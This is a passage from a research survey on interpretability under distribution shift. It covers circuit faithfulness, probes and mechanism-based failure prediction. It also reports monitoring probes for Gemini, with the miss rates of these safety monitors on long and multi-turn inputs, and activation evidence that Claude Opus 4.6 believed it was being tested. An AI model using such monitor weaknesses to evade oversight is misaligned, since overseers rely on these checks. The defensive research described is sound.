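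The sizes come from a coarse grid that roughly doubles at each step. "4,000 edges" therefore means that 2,000 were too few and 4,000 were enough. The faithfulness scores behind the main comparison show how much depends on where the thresholds fall:

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
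| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The two models differ by only 0.04 with 1,000 edges, but a threshold of 0.90 turns this into a fourfold difference in circuit size. The eightfold difference at 95% is also fragile, because the robust model's circuit reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 0.95 at every larger size tested, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold difference.

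Elimadi did not repeat the measurement on other samples of prompts or train the standard model more than once on the same text, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. The evidence does suggest that the standard model spreads the last tenth of the behaviour over more edges. But 16,000 edges is about half the graph, and even 1,000 is far too many for a person to follow one by one.

A second task, called greater-than, provides little further evidence. The model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" and should choose a number above 41. The robust model again needed fewer edges at 95% (2,000 against 8,000). But it also did worse at the task, scoring 0.442 against 0.671 (1 is perfect and 0 means no preference for correct years), so its smaller circuit could reflect a weaker behaviour.

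### Prompts with both names repeated

All these measurements use one kind of prompt. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, a circuit's faithfulness can also be a robustness target, with the prompts as the modifier.

The three-step procedure should fail if both names occur twice, because it would discard both. Wang and colleagues used this to predict errors, and in one set of such prompts GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. But the model was still right in most cases, which the procedure cannot explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the circuit itself on such prompts, made by inserting one or two extra sentences about Mary, such as "Mary was happy". Here faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

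| Prompt | Full model | 2022 circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to describe because it detected only one of the two repeated names. In the original prompts only John is repeated, so the circuit includes the paths that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats. Patching removes the corresponding paths from every other word. When Mary is also repeated, those heads get no information about that repeat, and the circuit discards John every time. The full model detects both repeats, so its prediction is less certain.

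Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 new edges for each extra mention of Mary. Faithfulness was 0.765 with one extra mention and 0.778 with two. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does, but the three-step explanation still doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. One clue is that one head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right one.

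### Worst-case prompts

Average faithfulness can also hide failures on the original kind of prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all million pairs. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is 0 when both give every next word the same probability.

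For the name circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for the greater-than task did better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

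This was a harsher test than the one the name circuit originally passed. The corrupted prompts could mention a different object and place, whereas the data set they came from changed only the names. Some of the divergence may come from patching in information about another object. The high average also suggests this, because it means the circuit's full set of predictions differed greatly from the model's on typical pairs, not just rare ones.

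### Many circuits for one task

Comparing the sizes of two models' circuits also assumes that each model has one circuit to measure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuit explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one satisfies the criteria for a valid explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

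Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the name task. They searched for one circuit, then for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits from 20 searches had just 11 edges in common. They conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task that share very few edges and are all active in normal use, so a discovered circuit is only one valid mechanism among many.

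Another possibility is that a large network contains many sets of edges that could do the task in isolation, whether or not the model uses them that way. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found makes this plausible. It has three edges, from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit was right 86.7% of the time. But in the full model, head 10.7 appears to be one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the scores of names.

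With its other inputs set to zero, this head gets no information about where to attend. It probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice, so Mary ends up with the higher score. If this speculative explanation is right, the three-edge circuit should have no clear preference when both names occur twice, whereas the full model usually still gets the answer right. Removing any two of these edges reduced the full model's accuracy to about 31%, so they matter there too, but they may do something different.

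The choice of prompts also affects which edges a search finds. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts and got different circuits from edge attribution patching, the method Elimadi's algorithm builds on. But circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, using words of different frequencies. Circuits for rare words were systematically larger, but edges found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

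This matters for comparing robust and standard models because it shows that one circuit can be larger than another without computing anything different. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn about a common shortcut in testing, which is to keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit instead of only the edges the researchers found. This can raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

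Sometimes the computation does differ between prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task. In GPT-2 Small the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the right name came first or second. One of the name movers received very different signals in the two clusters. When the right name came second, several heads marked it as the second item of a pair, a cue that cannot work when it comes first. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive.)

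Elimadi's 200 prompts are split equally between the two orders of the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the common practice of mixing prompts like this, because averaging over all of them assumes a single mechanism without testing for one. Measuring circuit size separately for each order would show whether robust training shrinks each mechanism or makes the two more alike.

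### Circuits with guarantees

Testing more prompts can't rule out a failure on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit agrees with its network throughout a region of inputs. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ the circuit and $\mathcal{Z}$ a set of balls around chosen inputs, they require

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

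To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use software that can prove bounds on its outputs. They remove components one at a time, restoring any whose removal makes the proof fail. A similar guarantee covers the patched values, so the circuit does not depend on one arbitrary choice of replacement values.

They tried this on small image networks. An ordinary search, which tests circuits only on sampled inputs, found circuits that met the requirement in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the data set. The proven circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10, they averaged 19.2 filters instead of 16.5, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

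Hadad and colleagues also show why the smallest circuit is hard to find. Suppose a circuit has one component that computes the answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing either of these two breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both, even though removing them together would do no harm. This cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their two guarantees together ensure this property. Elimadi's circuits lack it, as the fall from 0.97 to 0.92 shows.

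These proofs do not yet scale to large language models, and they cover only small changes to each input, which excludes inserting "Mary was happy" into a prompt. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same when someone edits the data set used to find it. For image classifiers, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate. They also stayed reliable on shifted data where ordinary circuits got worse.

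## Concept probes on data unlike their training data

A circuit that explains a model on one set of prompts may explain it badly on another. Similarly, a probe trained to detect a concept from a model's activations on labelled examples may detect it badly on other inputs. Companies now use probes to monitor language models on inputs that can be quite different from the labelled examples.

### Monitoring Gemini

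*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini language models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because many legitimate ones look similar, such as asking how a famous data breach worked or whether some code has security holes. A second language model could check every request, but that might double the cost of running the system. A probe costs over 10,000 times less because it reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway.

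The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, consisting mostly of software code. The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ and $w$ is the direction that the probe has learned. It flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

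A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each token of the request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 50-token request in a 100-token prompt gives an average of 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request gives an average of almost −1, so the probe misses it.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most, but the other tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh them. If each token of the request counts 150 times as much as each token outside it, the request has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 1% in the long one.

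Another design, MultiMax, has several scoring directions, called heads. It adds up each head's highest token score, so the other tokens cannot dilute a high score. But a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 100-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token one almost always does.

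The researchers selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for new designs. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
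|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

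The attention probe misses 87.88% of the long attacks, and nothing in the results on short attacks suggests that it would. Kramár and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The selected design had nearly the same error rates without training on any long inputs.

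Some kinds of shift still caused errors. In conversations with several turns, the selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks, although its training data included such conversations. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of these attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers deliberately accepted some misses when they set the thresholds, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

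Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe classified most inputs itself and passed on only the 8% it was least certain about. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

### Directions that separate the wrong thing

The averaging probe failed on long inputs because of how it combined its token scores. A probe can also fail because its direction does not represent the intended concept. Training favours any direction that separates the labelled examples, so a probe can learn a shortcut, as the chest X-ray classifiers did.

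In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a case from their work on detecting harmful requests. Their harmless examples included questions, but their harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks.

Suppose, for illustration, that activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 2 for instructions and 0 for questions. If the training data contain only harmful instructions, at (1, 2), and harmless questions, at (0, 0), a probe that puts its boundary midway between the groups flags an input when

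$$a + 2b > 2.5,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates. This rule is perfect on the training data and on held-out data from the same sources. But a harmful question, at (1, 0), scores 1 and passes as harmless, while a harmless instruction, at (0, 2), scores 4 and triggers a false alarm. The probe relies more on the form of the request than on its harmfulness because the form makes a bigger difference to the activations.

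### The same information with a different relation to the label

Engineers can remove a misleading cue once they know about it, as Smith and colleagues did by formatting their data more uniformly. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined a harder case, in which the concept itself may look different across data sets. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, using training data that differed from the test data to varying degrees.

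Each probe's score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves when the ones it rates least reliable are discarded. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers in the best possible order for discarding, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. The table shows results on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B for probes that use activations from the middle or last layer.

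| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other data sets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability the model gave its own answer, a baseline that needs no training, scored 0.57 on the same tests. The middle-layer probe beat it only when the training and test data came from the same data set. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 on new data, but the baseline was no better than chance either.

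The activations still contained the information. Linear probes performed well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each data set separately. But the relation between the activations and correctness differed between data sets, so a direction that indicated a correct answer in one could be useless or misleading in another.

Some design choices mattered only on new data. Probes that averaged the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and probes that used only the last token scored 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09.

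The size of the drop depends partly on how researchers measure correctness. The scores above use an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same middle-layer probe kept more of its performance, scoring 0.45 rather than 0.32 after training on one data set from a different task. A change of task also usually changes the subject, difficulty and length of the answers, so the settings differ in more than their distance from the test data. These other differences may explain why one data set from the same task was worse for training than one from a different task.

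### Boundaries that bend when features are compressed

The relation between a model's activations and a concept can change between data sets even if the model represents every concept in the same way in all of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Let $z$ be the feature strengths and $y = Wz$ the activations. A plane may separate two classes perfectly in the space of features, but the boundary between them may no longer be flat after $W$ compresses that space.

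Their smallest example has three features, at most two of which are active at once, and two dimensions. The probe has to detect whether feature 1 is above 0.5. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. To work through this with numbers, let the three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so that

$$y_1 = z_1 - z_3, \qquad y_2 = z_2 - z_3.$$

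In the training data, feature 1 is never active together with feature 3, so the rule $y_1 > 0.5$ always gives the right answer. It fails on the new combination:

| Active features | Strengths $z$ | Activations $y$ | Probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.9, 0.6, 0) | (0.9, 0.6) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.9, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.3) | No | No |
| 1 and 3 | (0.9, 0, 0.6) | (0.3, −0.6) | No | Yes |

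Feature 3 lowers the probe's reading of feature 1. If the strengths of both features are random values between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which feature 1 is above 0.5.

For the new combination, the correct rule is $y_1 - y_2 > 0.5$. The full boundary therefore bends where $y_2 = 0$, and no single straight line can follow it. A probe trained only on the new combination would learn that rule and classify those examples perfectly. This could explain why probes for correct answers work on each data set separately but not across data sets, though Stacey and colleagues did not test this.

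The feature strengths are still recoverable. For the activations (0.3, −0.6), every possible solution has the form

$$z = (0.3 + t,\; -0.6 + t,\; t),$$

because adding the same amount to all three features leaves $y$ unchanged. Strengths cannot be negative, so $t$ must be at least 0.6. Only $t = 0.6$ leaves one feature inactive, and it gives the right answer, (0.9, 0, 0.6).

For each input, sparse coding runs a new search through a given dictionary of feature directions to find a few that combine to reproduce the activations. A sparse autoencoder instead trains an encoder to estimate that combination in one pass, so the encoder can come to depend on which features usually occurred together in training.

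Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 of a million features are active, methods like sparse coding need about 920 dimensions to recover them, whereas linear probes need about 20,000. Many language models have layers of around 4,000 dimensions. The formulas behind these estimates contain unknown constants, which are effectively set to 1. The estimates therefore indicate a large difference but do not show that linear probes must fail in a particular model.

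### Probes, sparse autoencoders and sparse coding compared

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on simulated data with 50 to 10,000 features, testing them on feature combinations withheld from training. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate at every size, which shows that the task is solvable. When it had to learn the dictionary too, it was more accurate than linear probes with up to 500 features (92% against 83%) but less accurate with more.

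Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size. Their main problem was that many dictionary entries pointed in the wrong directions, so replacing the encoder with a separate calculation for each input hardly helped. With more training data, sparse coding learned much better dictionaries, but the autoencoders still lagged behind.

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real language model. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, sparse coding averaged 95.79%, linear probes 95.62% and sparse autoencoders 94.63%. The training and test texts came from the same distributions, so this comparison shows that sparse coding is practical at that scale but does not test whether it works better on new combinations.

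Smith and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent from the activations of a larger Gemma model. They tested on data from different collections than the training data, including harmful-looking text in harmless tasks, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words. They expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder entries to generalise better because it would be less able to pick up misleading cues.

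The linear probe generalized better instead, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. A classifier that used a single autoencoder entry could not fit even the training data. With about 20 entries, it did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but distinctly worse on new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly on new data. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.0018 below the ordinary probe on familiar test data and 0.048 below it on new data.

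The near-perfect linear probe is consistent with the geometric argument, which shows only that such a probe can fail. Features that overlap with harmful intent may have been weak or rare in the new data. AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks inputs, but a monitor needs a threshold that still works when the data change.

The autoencoders also helped improve the linear probe's data. The researchers had noticed the difference between their harmful and harmless examples through an autoencoder entry that responded to question marks, and they cleaned the data before making the comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods can find such cues too, and that adding autoencoder-based probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement.

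Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments provide little evidence about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not produce a sparse classifier that generalises better. He thinks a fairer test would let a person inspect the entries and exclude those that represent irrelevant cues.

His objection applies to the classifiers restricted to a few entries. It does not explain the loss on reconstructed activations, where the probe had no such restriction. That loss is therefore better evidence of a fault in the autoencoders. After these and other negative results, the Google DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still considered the autoencoders useful for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses.

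### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only a concept for which someone has collected examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by training one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The method needs no labels, so it cannot learn the kind of cue that separates a set of harmful examples from a set of harmless ones.

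Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested even though it had not written this, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. These checks matter because training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description may contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still mislead a human reader. The describing model could also do worse on activations unlike those it trained on, and might still write fluently.

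In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to monitor only their text. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations.

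## Predicting failures under shift from a model's internal mechanisms

Probes often fail on new data because they learn whatever separates their training examples. A predictor based on the activations that a model uses to compute its answers might do better. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by predicting which of a language model's answers would be wrong after the prompts changed.

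### Finding two checks inside the model

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, gets 96% of these questions right when the prices are in dollars. When the researchers replace the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't change the correct answers, accuracy falls to 91%. They aim to tell which of the lira answers are wrong.

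Earlier work had found that a language model solves this task with two checks, one for each bound, and answers "yes" only if the price passes both. To find where a model stores the result of a check, researchers copy activations from one prompt's run into another's. Suppose the bounds are 3 and 10 dollars, prompt A is about an item for 12 dollars and prompt B is about an item for 2 dollars:

| Run | Lower check | Upper check | Answer |
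|---|---|---|---|
| A (12 dollars) | Pass | Fail | No |
| B (2 dollars) | Fail | Pass | No |
| B, with A's lower check | Pass | Pass | Yes |

If the model answers "yes" after the swap, the copied activations probably hold the result of the lower check. If they held the whole price, the model would treat the item as costing 12 dollars and still answer "no".

The result of a check usually occupies only a few directions in a layer, so the swap replaces only those. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two activation vectors and the rows of $Q$ are the directions (at right angles and of length 1), the new activation is

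$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_B + Q^\top Q\,r_A.$$

For example, if the check lies along the first of two coordinates, with $r_A = (2, 5)$ and $r_B = (-2, 1)$, the result is $(2, 1)$. A method called distributed alignment search trains $Q$ on many pairs of prompts until the swaps produce the answers that the two-check algorithm predicts. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, all made from prompts the model had answered correctly. They found both checks at the position of the item's price in the prompt, with the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12.

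### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model reached a new answer through the same mechanism. Suppose the model says that an item for 12 lira costs between 3 and 10 lira. If this "yes" came from the usual computation, the upper check must have registered a pass. The researchers copy its activations into, say, ten dollar prompts that the model correctly answered "no" only because the item was too expensive. If the activations do encode a pass, all ten answers should change to "yes". If only two change, the score is 0.2, and the model probably got its answer some other way. In general, with $k$ dollar prompts, the score is

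$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{answer the algorithm predicts}\big].$$

This version detects departures from the model's usual mechanism better than mistakes made within it. If the model had wrongly computed a pass and then used it as normal, all ten answers would change and the wrong answer would get a perfect score.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the value of the check from the directions they located, and use its confidence as the score. If the classifier gives "pass" a probability of 0.98, the model's answer is probably right, but at 0.55 the activations lie near the boundary between "pass" and "fail", and the answer is more doubtful. Unlike a probe trained directly to predict correctness, this classifier needs no examples of wrong answers.

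### How well the predictions held up

Huang and colleagues measured success with the AUC, which here is the probability that a method scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one (guessing gives 0.5). For the price task, the table compares their methods with the model's confidence in its output and with two probes trained to predict correctness.

| Method | Dollars | Lira |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
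| Correctness probe, last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe, location of the checks | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The two correctness probes were best on dollars, but on lira they lost most of their advantage over guessing. One of them read the same activations as the successful methods, so choosing the right activations was not enough. Testing how the activations affect the answer helped more.

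Counterfactual simulation also needed a way to recognise the final "yes" or "no" in the model's output. A version that compared the first tokens of the output instead scored 0.624 on lira, no better than the model's confidence.

They repeated the comparison on four other tasks. One was the repeated-name task, for which other researchers had found a circuit in GPT-2 Small. The others were naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows one of the two changes they tried on each task.

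| Task and change | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

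Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines, but the gain varied widely between tasks. On prices and names, where the mechanism is well understood, it beat the better baseline in the tables by more than 0.2. On multiple choice and Harry Potter, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, the gain was 0.04 or less. Value probing was much less reliable, and on Chinese names it did worse than the model's confidence.

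The city task shows how the methods perform as a shift gets worse. The model was 89% accurate when the two example cities in the prompt were in Vietnam and 72% accurate when they were in Suriname. The AUC of the model's confidence fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. A monitor based on confidence would therefore have got worse as errors became more common.

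### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Huang and colleagues explain their results by saying that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this doesn't seem to hold.

They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones, reading from the left. The string `(())` satisfies both rules, and `()))` satisfies neither. The new test strings, such as `))((`, satisfy only the counting rule, so a model's answers on them show which rule it follows.

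All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they differed on the new ones. Some followed neither rule, including eighteen one-layer models that judged the new strings by their first symbol. This shortcut would have misclassified about half of the invalid training strings, so these models had evidently learned something better for familiar data, and a test on familiar strings could not have exposed the shortcut.

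Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads using only familiar strings. In some heads, attention at the end of the string differed between positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumbered the opening ones and all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. But 32% of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

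On held-out models, this attention rule had an AUC of 0.85, while a predictor that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay reached 0.95. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data, the attention rule did better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.54.

### What happened when they removed the patterns

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues replaced their attention with a uniform average over the preceding positions. One type of head attends to positions where closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones so far, and replacing its attention made models follow the nesting rule less. Another type attends to the other positions when the full string has equal numbers of both, and replacing its attention made models follow the rule more. Models with the second type were still more likely to follow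 the nesting rule, even though those heads seemed to reduce how much they followed it.

The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but not when they used familiar strings, the only ones available for a real prediction. With that classification, removing attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads of the second type also switched to the opposite pattern on new strings. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and work against it, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns used for the prediction did so.

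A second experiment avoids this complication. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts its question with "Doesn't", while one that follows the sentence's structure starts with "Does". Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to get new sentences right (AUC 0.76). Removing this attention pattern changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

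Even this does not prove that the heads are uninvolved, because other components may take over their role, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their own ablations. In the parentheses models, removing attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation tested on familiar data can therefore miss a mechanism that matters on new data.

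### Must an interpretation be causal to be predictive?

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. A doctor could use that link without believing that hair colour affects pain. Similarly, an attention pattern could be a by-product of learning the nesting rule and still reveal that a model has learned it.

This seems right, but the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model follows, using a correlation across many similar models whose behaviour on new data they had already tested. Huang and colleagues predict which individual answers of a single model are wrong. An engineer with one large model doesn't have 270 similar models to learn from, and a correlation found in other models may not hold for that one. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings suggests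 that such correlations do weaken.

A feature's effect on the answer gives some reason to expect the link between them to survive a shift, but doesn't guarantee it. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the output when swapped but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. The results on question formation suggest that a feature can also be predictive without having any causal effect that an ablation detects.

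*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its example is a translation model that renders "the doctor" as masculine in Spanish. Suppose that all doctors in the training data are men and all men in the data are doctors. A neuron that makes the output masculine might respond to doctors or to men, and we can't tell which from those data. But the two interpretations predict different responses to a male nurse, and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

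The paper rates four families of methods against its three standards, and none meets all three. It rates attention as failing every one, including prediction. The parentheses experiments are a counterexample, at least in small models. They suggest that we should judge a particular claim by its record of predictions, not by the family of methods that produced it.

### What the methods need in advance

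Counterfactual simulation requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, a set of prompts that the model has answered correctly, and usually a way to recognise the answer in the output. The method for locating variables also assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in the activations. The number of runs grows with the number of swaps, and Huang and colleagues left out a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required.

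The first requirement limits how useful the best results are. Anyone who knows the algorithm for the price task can compute the right answer with one line of code, so they don't need to predict whether the model is wrong. The same is true of the repeated names. The method would be more valuable for multiple-choice questions whose answers nobody has checked, but it gained little there.

Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge can be enough. For multiple choice, they assumed only that the model first selects an option's position and then outputs its symbol. They assumed nothing about how it works out the answer to a law or algebra question. They also suggest that automated tools could propose the algorithms. This is plausible, but they used mechanisms that other researchers had already proposed and verified, so their experiments don't show how well the method works with algorithms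 proposed by a tool.

Li and colleagues needed to know the two candidate rules to recognise which attention heads were informative. A predictor based on general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did not need that knowledge and did slightly better (0.88), but it had to be trained on models whose behaviour on new strings was already known.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

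*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a competition to judge the robustness of language models on olympiad problems, where nobody knows in advance which algorithm a model will use. Participants are given a problem and a model that solves it, and they decide whether the model would still succeed after certain changes to the problem. They may use the model's weights and activations as well as its output probabilities. The competition is one of 16 accepted for the 2026 NeurIPS conference (NeurIPS, 2026). Many of the problems and models come from a separate competition, the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO).

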